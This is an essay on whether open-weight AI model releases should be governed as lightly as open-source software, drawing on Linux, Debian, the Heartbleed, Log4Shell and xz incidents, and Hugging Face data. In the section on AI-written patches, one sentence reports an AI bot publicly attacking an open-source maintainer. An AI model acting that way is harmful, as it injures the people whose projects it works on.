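# Should AI model releases be governed as lightly as open-source software?

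## What open source, open weights and minimal governance mean

Open-source software has source code that anyone may use, study, change and share under a public licence. The Linux operating system, the Apache web server and the Python programming language are all open source, and much of the world's computing runs on them. The people who write this software mostly govern it themselves. They decide which changes to accept, and no outside body has to approve a new version before its release.

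AI companies now publish some of their models similarly, for anyone to download, and many call this "open source". Governments, companies and researchers disagree about whether the light governance of open-source software suits these models too. The answer depends partly on how much a model resembles a program.

### What a download contains

Source code is the set of instructions a programmer writes in a language people can read. A tool called a compiler turns it into a file a computer can run. Anyone who has the source code can read it to find out why the program behaves as it does, or edit and recompile it to change that behavior.

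An AI model also has source code, but the code accounts for only part of its behaviour. The code defines the model's architecture, which is the arrangement of calculations that turns an input into an output. Those calculations use a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, the developer runs the model on an enormous body of text or images while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the outputs fit the data better. When training ends, the weights stay fixed, and they determine what the model can do and how it writes. Fine-tuning is further training that changes an existing model's behaviour at a small fraction of its original cost. For example, a health technology firm might fine-tune a general model on medical records to make a diagnostic tool.

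An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. A closed model's weights stay with the developer, and other people can use the model only through the developer's website, app or similar service.

The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a set of answers titled *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*. Its example of an ordinary program is the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. People programmed the kernel, developers can read its source, and anyone can reliably rebuild the runnable file from that source. If part of the kernel crashes, a competent programmer can look for the faulty lines and replace them.

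Now suppose the same person downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It led the open-weight models compared on 3 December in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). The download consists mainly of numbers, 2.8 trillion of them according to the Korean news site Wikitree (송, 2026), or 2.8 terabytes at one byte per number. Nobody can read them to find out why the model answers as it does. If it gives bad medical advice, the downloader has no faulty line to correct, but can fine-tune the model on better examples and test whether the fault has gone.

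The weights also come without the service that surrounds a closed model. Anthropic, which makes the closed model Claude, screens queries for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut down accounts. A downloaded model has no such filters and nobody can revoke access to it, as *MIT Technology Review* reported in an article summarised by *Media Monitor* (2026). Whoever runs the model can choose whether to add filters. For similar reasons, Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, distinguish open models from open AI systems. A system includes the interface, content moderation and anything else between the model and its users, and they treat safety measures as part of the system.

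Most software runs on an ordinary computer, but the largest AI models need expensive specialised chips. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) argues for publicly funded AI infrastructure because few organisations can supply the data and computing power needed to train, adapt and serve an open model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in August 2025 that models small enough to fit on consumer graphics cards catch up with the best models of the day within a year (*Open-weight models*). So most individuals lack the hardware to run the newest open model at home, but they can run one of the same ability before long.

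### The 2024 definition of open-source AI

The older definition of open source, written for programs, requires the source code in the form a programmer would prefer to modify. Nobody had a clear idea what that form was for a model. Basdevant and colleagues consider whether the dataset is the "source code" of the weights or the trained model is itself the thing one modifies. Neither fits well. If part of the training data turns out to be fraudulent, or someone withdraws consent to its use, the developer has no simple way to remove it from the weights without retraining.

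The Open Source Initiative settled on an answer in 2024. An AI system is open source if its terms leave everyone free to use it for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it for any purpose, and to share it with or without changes. Since these freedoms mean little to someone who lacks the materials, the developer must also supply:

- data information, detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, with a list of the training data that others can get and where to get it
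- the complete code for preparing the data, training the system and running it
- the parameters, which include the weights

The Open Source Initiative does not require developers to release training data that they cannot lawfully share. It gives the example of medicine, where privacy law would otherwise rule out open-source AI. A hospital can use a detailed description of the missing records to assemble a similar set from its own patients. Some critics wanted developers to release all the data, arguing that nobody can fully reproduce or audit a model without it. The Initiative replied that such a rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche.

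Even with that allowance most well-known "open" models fall short. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Untangling AI Openness*, a law review article of 2026, checked what the developers of ten leading models had published. Six of the ten had public weights:

| Model | Weights | Training code | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Qwen3 | Public, permissive licence | Private | Private |
| DeepSeek R1 | Public, permissive licence | Private | Private |
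| Google Gemma 3 | Public, restricted licence | Private | Private |
| Meta Llama 4 | Public, restricted licence | Private | Private |
| Nvidia Nemotron 4 340B | Public, permissive licence | Public, permissive licence | Partly open |
| xAI Grok 1 | Public, permissive licence | Private | Private |

Five of them don't qualify because their training code is private, whatever licence covers the weights. The restricted licences are a further obstacle. The terms of Llama 3.1, an earlier model in Meta's series, required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for a separate licence, and a policy listed uses that Meta forbade to everyone. Both conditions conflict with the freedom to use the system for any purpose without asking permission.

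Developers have reasons for holding the rest back. Mistral, a French company, told users that it could not describe its training data because the field was so competitive, and the copyright lawsuits against OpenAI have given other developers a motive not to disclose their own data. Nobel and colleagues also see "openwashing", the practice of presenting a release as open source to benefit from the term's good reputation, and sometimes its legal privileges, when the release is much less open.

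Volunteers who tested the draft definition found that Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 met it. Most of these models came from research groups, and none is a leading commercial product. The volunteers judged that BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably pass with different legal terms, and that Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025) also list IBM's Granite series and "many other commercially-produced systems" as failing.

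OpenForum Europe's *OFE statement on the release of OSI Open Source AI Definition 1.0* welcomes the definition's yes-or-no test because people either have the four freedoms or they do not, and talk of degrees would blur the test. Nobel and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They divide an AI system into eight components: computing hardware, data, source code, weights, system prompts (standing instructions that shape a model's replies), operational controls and records, the applications people use, and the human workforce. A developer can open each of these to a different degree, with different benefits and risks, and one closed component can limit the value of an open one. For example, open weights are of little use to someone who cannot get the chips to run them. They also worry that all-or-nothing thinking makes a ban on open models look like an ordinary policy option. Governments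 have tried to restrict narrow categories of code, such as strong encryption, but have never come close to outlawing open-source software in general.

A yes-or-no test works well for deciding who may use a label, but looking at which components are released is more useful for deciding what to regulate, because the weights alone confer most of the practical power. The Open Source Initiative itself observes that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily work from its training data. A model can therefore fail the definition by a wide margin and still give a downloader nearly everything needed to adapt it for new purposes, good or bad. The downloader mainly loses the chance to examine how the model was made, and that kind of scrutiny is a large part of what people praise in open-source software.

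### Production, release and use

Rules can govern how people produce a program or model, whether they release it, and how others use it. Open-source projects regulate production closely. Anyone may report a fault or propose a change, but the project's maintainers decide what enters the official version. At the Apache Software Foundation, which oversees the Apache web server and many other projects, a board manages the money and intellectual property, while a committee for each project makes the technical decisions.

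Few other rules apply to open-source software. Programmers need no permit to publish, and anyone who dislikes the official version may copy it, alter it and publish the result, which programmers call a fork. Licences set some terms. A "copyleft" licence such as the GNU General Public License, which covers Linux, requires anyone who distributes a modified version to use the same licence. "Permissive" licences require little more than credit to the original authors. Neither sort restricts how people use the program, and a licence that did so would not count as open source under the Open Source Initiative's definitions. The Initiative also left safety limits out of its AI definition and called responsible development and government regulation "a separate conversation". General law still applies. For example, a US court once barred a developer from publishing an open-source program that defeated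 the encryption on DVDs.

Open-source practice puts the most effort into public review, such as the review that precedes a new version of Linux. Most open-weight models don't get this review before release. A company develops the model in private, with its own data and training code, and outsiders first see the finished weights. Applying open-source habits to such a model therefore preserves free release and free use, but not public review. This weakens any argument that infers the safety of a downloadable model from Linux's good record. It isn't a decisive reason to withhold weights, because the company may have tested its model carefully, and many small open-source programs are also released without anyone but the author having looked at them.

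Minimal or organic governance means letting a community's rules grow out of its own practice, with no outside body deciding what may be released. A software project, for example, might begin with one author who accepts or rejects every change. As more people contribute, the regulars develop habits about how to submit a change and who checks it, and at some point, often after a quarrel, somebody writes the habits down. These rules may be strict, since "minimal" refers only to the amount of outside control.

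### The question and the main positions

Views differ on whether developers should be as free to publish a model's weights as programmers are to publish code. One position is to release freely. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues for permitting powerful open models by default and restricting them only where they pose an unacceptable risk that no less burdensome measure can reduce. Others would release on conditions, and many experts favour a staged release in which a model starts out closed and becomes more accessible as its safety is established. The most restrictive of the main positions is to withhold the weights of the most capable models, at least at first. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, records calls to restrict capabilities above certain thresholds and keep smaller models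 fully open.

In practice these positions overlap. The AI Frontiers essay accepts that some risks would justify a restriction, and a high enough threshold would leave nearly every model unrestricted. Much of the disagreement is over the burden of proof. Under free release, the regulator must produce good evidence of harm before intervening, while under staged release the developer must produce good evidence of safety before moving to the next stage. Some advocates on both sides also have a financial stake. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips that run open models, wants the United States to develop more of them. Dario Amodei urges more caution, and his company, Anthropic, sells access to closed models.

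The models in dispute are close to the best available. By Raschka's measure, on 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the leading closed models, and Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was about six months behind. Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months from January onward. Raschka's comparison covers only closed models that the public can use, so the gap with models the laboratories have not released may be larger.

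## How open-source software communities govern themselves

About 2,000 developers work on the Linux kernel each year, and a typical release contains around 13,000 changes. No developer can simply add a change to the kernel. The easiest way to see who controls the code is to follow one change from its author to a user's laptop.

### The path of a change

According to the Linux kernel documentation's *How the development process works*, only Linus Torvalds, who started Linux in 1991, can merge a patch (a proposed code change) into the official kernel, and several other people usually have to approve it before it reaches him.

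The developer first posts the patch to a public mailing list for wireless networking, where anyone can comment. Commenters have no formal veto, but a serious objection usually means a rewrite. A maintainer, a developer with overall responsibility for part of the code, must then approve the patch. The maintainer for wireless drivers can add it to a separate copy of the kernel, ask for changes or reject it. Most maintainers have day jobs, and a patch can stall simply because its maintainer is busy. Authors sometimes have to keep updating and resubmitting work that nobody has objected to.

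The patch then goes to the maintainer for networking as a whole, who can also refuse it. Meanwhile, a test version called linux-next combines it with pending work from the rest of the kernel, and testers may find that it conflicts with someone else's patch.

Every two or three months, Linus Torvalds opens a "merge window" of about two weeks, when senior maintainers ask him to add the patches they have collected to the Linux kernel. He can refuse, but he mostly trusts them. He personally picked only 112 of the more than 9,500 patches in version 2.6.38. After the window closes, developers spend six to ten weeks testing the new kernel and accept little except fixes. If a battery patch breaks laptops that used to work, they will probably remove it.

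The new kernel then has to reach users. Most people get Linux from a distributor such as Debian or Red Hat, or inside a product such as an Android phone. The distributor chooses a kernel version, adds its own changes, tests the result and releases it as an update. The distributor can leave the new wireless code switched off, and users can decline to install the update.

Fixes follow a similar process. If someone finds a security flaw in the battery code a year later, the fix normally goes into the official kernel first. A small team under Greg Kroah-Hartman then copies it into the versions people already run, and the distributors pass it on.

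### Maintainers, reputation and the right to leave

Few projects have this many layers. A small one may have a single author who does everything. Larger ones usually distinguish contributors, who propose changes, from committers, who have "commit rights" and can alter the official copy directly. Open Source Guides' *Understanding governance for your growing project* points out that each project decides what these titles mean. In some, only the maintainers have commit rights.

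People mostly earn commit rights by reputation. Patches, reviews and arguments are public, so a maintainer can look through years of someone's work before trusting them with the official copy. At the Apache Software Foundation, each project's committee votes on whom to admit. Drost-Fromm and Tompkins (2021), who both belonged to the foundation, wrote in *Open Source Community Governance the Apache Way* that well-governed communities of contributors succeed more over time than projects with a single owner. They based this on their own experience rather than a comparison of projects.

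Contributors who dislike how a project is run can fork it and carry on under a new name. In 2010, many of the volunteers behind the office suite OpenOffice distrusted its new owner, Oracle, and started LibreOffice from the same code. Most Linux distributors soon switched to it. In *Open Source Software Development as a Model for Internet Governance*, Malcolm (2007) saw this ability to leave as a protection for the less powerful participants in a network.

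A group that forks a project, though, has to fix bugs, find contributors and persuade users to move, and the two versions diverge over time. A company with paid engineers can do this much more easily than a hospital that uses the program. The threat of a fork therefore restrains maintainers mainly when the people who are unhappy could plausibly do the work.

The licence can also bind outsiders. *Networks of (anti-)trust*, Meyer's review of research on open-source infrastructure, describes lawsuits from 2001 onward over breaches of the GNU General Public License. These lawsuits forced companies including Skype and D-Link to remove code from their products or publish the source. Even the most informal project therefore relies on copyright law and the courts.

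### From habits to written rules

Paul de Laat's *Governance of open source software* (2007) divides open-source governance into three types. Under "spontaneous" governance, people coordinate through the licence, shared habits and concern for their reputations, without explicit rules. Internal governance adds deliberate structure, such as defined roles, voting and procedures for accepting code. Governance towards outside parties deals with companies, courts and the public, often through a non-profit foundation that can own trademarks and receive donations. De Laat also saw the three as rough historical phases, and many large projects now have all of them. Linux, for example, has mailing-list etiquette, a chain of maintainers and the Linux Foundation.

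In *The emergence of governance norms in volunteer-driven open source communities*, Boehm links changes in governance to a community's size. Small groups can settle issues as they come up, medium-sized ones look for consensus, and large ones eventually need formal organisation. Unwritten rules also tend to favour people who have been around long enough to know them.

The best-documented case is Debian, a volunteer project that assembles a complete operating system around the Linux kernel. *The Emergence of Governance in an Open Source Community* (O'Mahony and Ferraro, 2007) traces its first 13 years using election debates, 47 interviews and more than 17,000 mailing-list messages. By the end of that period, Debian had over 1,000 members in more than 40 countries.

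Debian's founder listened to contributors but had the final say. When he left in 1996, he gave the job to a trusted lieutenant without consulting anyone else. Many developers resented it when the new leader began calling himself "President" and launched a series of organisational projects. He proposed an elected board, partly to give the leadership some legitimacy, but developers persuaded him to withdraw from its first election. His successor led a year of public drafting of a constitution, which 357 developers ratified.

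The constitution created an official leader with tightly limited powers:

- The leader must make decisions consistent with the consensus of the developers.
- The leader has no more say than any other member over what goes into the code.
- Any member can propose a vote to overrule or remove the leader.
- A separate technical committee settles technical disputes, and needs a three-quarters majority to overrule a developer.

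Members seldom used their power to overrule. O'Mahony and Ferraro counted five general votes in eight years. When some developers tried to remove the leader in 2006, they used the procedure for doing so and kept to the rules after they lost.

Although Debian's developers were wary of authority, they never elected a candidate who promised to leave them alone, or one who offered mainly to manage the technical work. From 2003 to 2006 every winner stressed motivating volunteers and holding the organisation together. O'Mahony and Ferraro also found that members of the 2003 leadership team looked after about as many software packages as other developers (10.9 against 9.3) but had met far more fellow developers in person (43 against 9). Some of that gap may come from the jobs themselves, since anyone coordinating a release has to talk to a lot of people. Still, writing good code was evidently not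 enough to become a leader. *Transition of Governance in a Mature Open Software Source Community* (Sadowski, Sadowski-Rasters and Duysters, 2007) likewise attributes Debian's constitution and elected leaders to the demands of a maturing project.

Debian might be unusual. *Patterns in the Transition From Founder-Leadership to Community Governance of Open Source* (Noori, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) covers 637 projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. Each had a written constitution, normally a file called GOVERNANCE.md, and the study used software to compare its earliest and latest versions up to 2022. On average, the number of kinds of role mentioned rose from 3.5 to 4.0, and the number of kinds of action from 3.9 to 4.5. After adjusting for the greater length of later documents, about half or less of each increase remained. The share of the text containing rules for oversight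 bodies grew but stayed under 3%, while the share about project leaders hardly changed.

These changes are modest, partly because of the sample. In more than half of the projects, the two versions dated from the same day, so only 279 projects had versions from different days. The sample also excludes projects that never wrote a constitution, and most projects on GitHub still have one founder in charge. Written rules may also not match practice, since a file can describe a committee that never meets. The study therefore shows that projects tend to add to their written rules, but it can't show how often founders give up power.

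The constitutions also used words such as "can" and "may" about 40 times as often as "cannot" and "must not". Such constitutions mostly set out who may do what. This fits the voluntary character of the work, since a volunteer who dislikes an order can leave.

### Why light outside control usually works

Several properties of software make this arrangement safer than it may sound. Skilled outsiders can read the code and look for faults. When they find one, a programmer can usually change the lines responsible, whereas nobody can repair a trained model's weights in the same way. Distributors can then send the corrected program to millions of computers. The people harmed by a fault are often users of the program, who can complain, send a fix or switch to something else. Many users are large companies with engineers and a strong interest in keeping the software working.

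Public code helps only if competent people read it and users install the fixes. Meyer cites a 2003 study by Healy and Schussman in which the median open-source project had one contributor. She also warns that most research on open-source development rests on a few successful projects. Debian and Linux show what self-government can achieve, but they are poor evidence about the average project. Three well-known failures better show the limits of self-government.

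### Heartbleed, Log4Shell and xz

OpenSSL is a library (code that other programs use) that encrypts much of the traffic on the internet. At the end of 2011, its developers accepted a patch that added "heartbeats", short messages that one computer sends to check that another is still connected. The sender states how long the message is, and the other computer sends the same message back. The new code did not check whether the stated length was true. An attacker could send a single byte, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive whatever was next in the server's memory, possibly including passwords and encryption keys.

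Anyone could have read the faulty lines, but nobody reported them for 27 months. A Google engineer and a team at the Finnish company Codenomicon then found the flaw independently. The public learned of it in April 2014, under the name Heartbleed, and OpenSSL released a fix the same day. Meyer notes that only a few people, mostly volunteers, maintained the library, while huge companies built it into their products. Developers of the operating system OpenBSD were unhappy enough with the code to fork it as LibreSSL.

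In this case, repair and forking worked but review failed. The harm also reached people who were in no position to complain to OpenSSL. Canada's tax agency reported that someone had used Heartbleed to take the social insurance numbers of about 900 taxpayers. Few of them are likely to have known that OpenSSL existed, let alone been able to choose another library.

The Log4Shell vulnerability of 2021 was mainly a failure of distribution. Log4j is an Apache library that records events in a program, such as failed logins. One of its features treated certain text in those records as an instruction to fetch something from another computer. An attacker could type a short string into a login box or a game's chat window, and the server would download and run malicious code when it recorded the string. Volunteers had added the feature in 2013 at a user's request.

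Chen Zhaojun, of Alibaba's cloud security team, privately reported the flaw in Log4j on 24 November 2021. The maintainers published a fix about two weeks later, as attacks spread, and needed three more releases in December to close related holes. Even then, many organisations did not know whether they used Log4j, because it was built into products they had bought. A US government review board concluded in 2022 that vulnerable copies would remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer.

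For years, one tired volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found in most versions of Linux. In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending helpful patches. Other accounts, probably part of the same operation, complained that Collin was too slow and urged him to share control. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and, in February 2024, deliberately published a release containing a hidden backdoor. On some systems, it would have let the attacker run commands through SSH, the program administrators use to log in to remote computers.

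Much of the malicious code was disguised as test data. A script needed to activate it was in the packaged release but not in the public source repository, so even a careful reader of the repository would have missed it. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long. He investigated and published a warning on 29 March, roughly five weeks after the release. Distributors quickly went back to older versions, and the backdoor never reached most of the stable systems that companies run.

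People draw opposite lessons from this. Freund could trace the problem because he had access to the source code, which he could not have had for a closed product. But he found it partly by luck, and the attacker got in through the normal route, spending two years doing useful work in public until an overburdened maintainer trusted them. Reputation is a weaker safeguard against someone willing to spend that long earning trust in bad faith.

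### Outside governance since Heartbleed

After Heartbleed, the Linux Foundation and several large technology companies set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative to pay for work on neglected but important projects. The Open Source Security Foundation took over this role in 2020. It offers training, funds security work and develops tools, such as ones that let users check that a download came from the project. Its members include most of the big technology companies, but projects can ignore its advice and it cannot stop a release.

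The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act goes further, because it is law. It came into force in December 2024 and covers products with digital parts sold in the EU, from baby monitors to operating systems. Most duties fall on manufacturers. A company that builds an open-source library into a router must check the library, deal with security flaws during the router's support period, and warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting such a flaw. If it finds a flaw in the library, it must tell the maintainers and share any fix it has written. The reporting rules for manufacturers have applied since 11 September 2026, and most other duties will apply from 11 December 2027.

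The EU's Cyber Resilience Act doesn't cover volunteers who publish code without a commercial purpose. Between these volunteers and manufacturers, it creates a category called the "open-source software steward". A steward is an organisation, such as a foundation, that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use but isn't its manufacturer. It must have a documented security policy, cooperate with the authorities when they ask about a risk, and report actively exploited flaws in software it helps to develop. It doesn't have to guarantee the code, and the authorities can't fine it for breaking these rules.

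The Act places the heaviest duties on whoever sells a product, which seems sensible after Log4Shell. The volunteers behind Log4j had no list of the companies using their library, but each company could have kept a list of what was in its own products. The law does not require a steward to get permission before publishing a new version. It also eases the assessment rules for open-source software in certain important categories of product, if the manufacturer makes the technical documentation public.

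### AI-written patches and AI-found bugs

The shortage of maintainers became much more visible in 2026. AI systems can now write a plausible patch or bug report in minutes, but maintainers still have to decide whether each one is correct.

Willy Tarreau, a long-standing kernel developer, said the kernel's private security list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier (quoted in Willison, 2026). That rose to around ten a week, with worthless AI reports making up the difference. Since the start of 2026 the list had received between five and ten a day, most of them correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers. Duplicate reports added to the work, because different people using similar tools were finding the same bug. By May Torvalds was calling the list "almost entirely unmanageable". Tom's Hardware reported that he urged people who find a bug with AI to "create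 a patch too".

The number of security flaws fixed in each kernel release has also risen. It stayed at around 500 for several years, then reached about 1,200 in version 7.0 and nearly 2,000 in version 7.2, according to Linux Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release*. Many of the flaws are minor, and better tools find old mistakes as well as new ones, so the increase doesn't mean that the code got four times worse. Finding the flaws is good for users in the long run, provided that fixes reach users before attackers do.

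Fixing flaws before attackers exploit them is becoming harder. Kroah-Hartman presented figures in South Korea for the average time attackers take to exploit a flaw: 63 days in 2018, 5 days in 2024 and minus 7 days in 2026. The negative figure means that attacks now begin, on average, before a fix is out. Rushing out fixes can also cause problems. Brown, in *Zack's Kernel News*, relays one user's complaint that the kernel team had issued several new versions within days, some of them to correct incomplete fixes.

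Smaller projects have fewer people available. The program curl, which transfers data over networks, has billions of installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2026), wrote in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that he had stopped paying rewards for reported flaws on 1 February because so many reports were invented by AI, including made-up crashes. The quality later improved sharply, but the volume stayed high, and each credible report took hours or even days to assess. Confirmed flaws were usually quick to fix, though few reports came with a fix.

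Others have reacted in the same way. HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty, which paid people who found flaws in widely used open-source software, is among the programmes that have closed or cut back, according to TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'*. Garland (2026) reported in October, in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*, that Google had frozen its own bug bounty for open-source software.

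A Linux Foundation survey found that poor AI-written contributions affect large projects most, and that maintainers of those projects now rank burnout as their top concern (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*). Automated contributors also have no reputation to protect. In one case, an AI bot publicly attacked an open-source maintainer (LWN, 2026, *Leading items*).

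Open-source projects are only starting to write rules for AI-assisted contributions. In *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 50 GitHub repositories and found none with a project-wide system for handling these contributions, although some had scattered rules. They designed a template in which a project states what evidence a contributor must supply and which changes are risky. In a trial with 15 people, reviewers using the template identified a contribution's risk level correctly in 37 of 38 cases, compared with 15 of 37 without it. The trial was small, and Gao and colleagues were testing their own design. The template also moves work back to contributors, who may get an AI to fill in the evidence.

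The companies that own the AI tools can also check the findings themselves. In a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft, staff reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). This spares maintainers a lot of reading but makes them more dependent on large companies to decide what deserves their attention.

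### How minimal is it?

"Minimal" is still a fairly accurate description of how release is governed. Programmers don't need anyone's permission to publish, and the Cyber Resilience Act won't change that for someone with no commercial purpose. No authority can order Torvalds to merge the battery patch, either.

Open-source software is governed less lightly before and after its release than the word "lightly" suggests. The Linux kernel has several layers of people who can refuse a change, and Debian has a constitution, elections and something close to a court. These internal rules are better described as organic. Once a company puts the software in a product, ordinary commercial law applies, and the EU is introducing specific duties for the company to keep it secure.

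Light governance at release also depends on a good deal of work by others, including reviewers, distributors and the administrators who install updates. Where nobody does that work, as with OpenSSL before 2014 or XZ Utils under one exhausted volunteer, a project has few outside rules and little governance of its own, even though millions of people may depend on it.

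## Whether such communities form around released AI models

Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, borrows much of its layout from GitHub. Each model has a page with its files, a description called a model card, and a "Community" tab where anyone can ask a question or propose a change to the files (a pull request). If open-weight models had reviewers and maintainers like those of the Linux kernel, some of those people's work should be visible in the Community tabs.

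In *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025) looked for such communities in data on 1,122,334 models from 247,838 authors, covering May 2022 to December 2024. Only 94,997 of the models, or 8.5%, had at least one comment or pull request. This low share is weaker evidence against such communities than it may seem, because anyone can upload an experiment and forget about it, and plenty of programs on GitHub have no contributor besides their author. The later history of the models that did attract people is more informative.

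### Three patterns of activity

In the most common pattern, obsolescence, a new model attracts a burst of comments, the number falls steeply over about 50 days, and the discussion then dwindles or stops as people turn to newer models. Models with any activity drew about two participants and stayed active for 43 days on average. Popularity didn't prevent the decline. Choksi and colleagues scored each model's activity on a scale where −1 means that every week was quieter than the one before, and models with more than 100 contributors generally scored below −0.3. Popular open-source projects, by contrast, tend to last longer than obscure ones.

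Some communities outlive the models they discuss, and Choksi and colleagues call them nomadic. Their main example is people who use MLX, Apple's software for running AI models on its own chips. Many comments came from users having trouble running a model. When a new model came out, they moved to its page and the old one went quiet. The same happened with models for finance, art and role-playing. The equivalent in open source would be most of a project's community leaving for a rival version every 50 days.

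A few models had a persistent community. To find them, Choksi and colleagues counted the different people active on each model every week and added up the weekly counts, so a model with ten people who stayed for ten weeks ranked above one with 50 people who came once. One of the top models, Geneformer, predicts patterns in gene activity. It comes closest to an ordinary open-source project because outsiders submitted real technical improvements and the maintainer replied to people who asked for missing code and data.

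Other persistent communities look more like a help desk. A single Hugging Face employee wrote 29% of the comments on Whisper-large-v2, OpenAI's speech recognition model. On the page for Meta's Llama 3 8B, much of the discussion was about getting access to the model, which Meta required people to apply for. One thread about rejected applications drew 53 replies, and in several comments users pointed to copies that others had uploaded.

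To explain these differences, Choksi and colleagues separate two kinds of openness. A model has process openness if the developer publishes everything needed to reproduce it exactly, including the training data, and use openness if people may use it without restrictions. Open-source software normally has both, because anyone who can read the source code can work out roughly how the program was made. Of the 11 models they classified, only Geneformer had both. Some of the labels are debatable. For example, they count Mistral 7B as restricted in use, although it has the same permissive licence as Geneformer. The distinction still matters, because a model that will be out of date in two months is more useful to other developers if they can learn from it how to build the next one.

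The Hugging Face data cover only some of the activity around released models, and they end in December 2024. Developers also talk on GitHub, Reddit and the chat service Discord, and some of the busiest groups use Hugging Face only to store their weights. The data are good evidence that few outsiders help to maintain a released model, but weaker evidence about how much people cooperate elsewhere.

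### Why a model attracts less joint work than code

Suppose an open-weight model garbles Polish court terms, so a lawyer in Kraków fine-tunes it on Polish judgments. This produces a new set of weights rather than a small correction that a maintainer could check. The original developer can't read the weights to see what else has changed, and would have to test the whole model again before adopting them. People also blend the weights of different models, as in OrangeMix, a popular generator of anime images, but nobody can review a blend line by line. Most improvements therefore become separate models, and the pull requests that developers receive are mostly about documentation.

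Training also takes a lot of computing power and is hard to share out. StarCoderBase, a code-writing model from a research collaboration called BigCode, took 320,256 chip-hours to train, according to *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023). That is enough to keep the project's cluster of 512 chips busy for 26 days, and few volunteers can contribute to that from home. Expertise is scarce too. For *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), Linåker, Osborne and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language model projects. One, from the Polish non-profit SpeakLeash, said that involving 300 people in training would be "very unoptimized".

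Developers also have little reason to keep improving an old model when they could use the same computing power on a better one. This weakens the threat of a fork, a threat that restrains the maintainers of some software projects. By the time unhappy users had organised a rival version of a model, most other users would have switched to a newer one.

These obstacles apply to the weights themselves, but much of the work around them is ordinary software, which people can develop together as they do other open-source projects. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, maintains the LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used program for testing language models, and researchers elsewhere contribute new tests to it. EleutherAI's library for training models gets far fewer outside contributions because the work requires so much expertise.

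### Who decided what to build and release

Outsiders have the least say in projects run by companies. Linåker and colleagues found that Meta developed Llama with little outside collaboration before release and made the final decisions about its design. Public research bodies tend to work through contracts. AI Singapore, which makes models for Southeast Asian languages, generally signs an agreement about what each partner will contribute, and ten German organisations divided up the work on a European model, OpenGPT-X, under the terms of a grant.

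EleutherAI, BigScience and BigCode went further towards governing themselves. EleutherAI began in July 2020 as an attempt to make a public equivalent of OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Its members Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) write in *EleutherAI* that anyone could join its Discord server, there was no formal membership, and nearly all discussion was public. Someone with an idea would run early experiments, recruit volunteers and then ask for a share of the group's donated computing power. This process produced GPT-NeoX-20B, which at its release was the largest English language model that anyone could download.

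The arrangement had drawbacks. Volunteers lost interest and left work unfinished, and other laboratories could take an idea from the public chat and publish it first. Phang and colleagues also worried that open discussion might spread information with harmful uses. They considered major releases carefully but could not vet every conversation, so they relied on "community norms" for the rest. EleutherAI has since become more formal, like many software projects before it. Its core team now controls the training library and the Evaluation Harness because so many people depend on them, while members still run their own projects on Discord.

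BigScience, a much larger effort, ran from May 2021 to July 2022. More than 1,000 volunteers built BLOOM, a multilingual language model, on a French public supercomputer. They divided into working groups on subjects such as data, modelling and hardware, and drew up an ethical charter. As *Stronger Together* (2023) explains, the charter set out the project's values, the model card recorded what BLOOM could and couldn't do, and both informed the licence. But Hugging Face had the most power. Between 12 and 45 of its employees worked on the project full time, and only they dealt with the supercomputer's administrators. The company's chief scientific officer had the final say, whereas Debian's developers could vote their leader out. An EleutherAI interviewee thought BigScience had relied too much on committees, which took a lot of time and produced compromises rather than agreement.

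BigCode followed in September 2022, led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow. By May 2023 it had 675 participants. Applicants needed a professional research background, and a steering committee settled whatever the working groups couldn't.

BigCode's most interesting rules protected people outside the project, and no regulator had required them. BigCode trained its models on public code from GitHub and took only code under permissive licences. It also built a tool that let programmers check whether their work was in the dataset and ask for its removal. Only 44 people had opted out by the time the StarCoder models were ready to train. Some of them said BigCode should have asked permission first, or that using their code without payment was unfair. Removal might also miss copies of the code in other people's projects, and it could not change models already trained.

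All three projects show that a community can make serious rules for a model, including rules meant to benefit outsiders. But such communities depend heavily on whoever supplies the computers. A volunteer who dislikes the decisions at BigScience can leave, but would lose access to the supercomputer.

### After the release

Far more people take part once a model's weights are public. A Meta employee told Linåker and colleagues that people had downloaded Llama models and their derivatives 650 million times and uploaded about 60,000 fine-tuned versions. GoTo, an Indonesian company, used AI Singapore's model to build a customer service assistant that works in Javanese and Sundanese. When the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published a dataset for refining models, outside developers used it on more than 130 models within three months.

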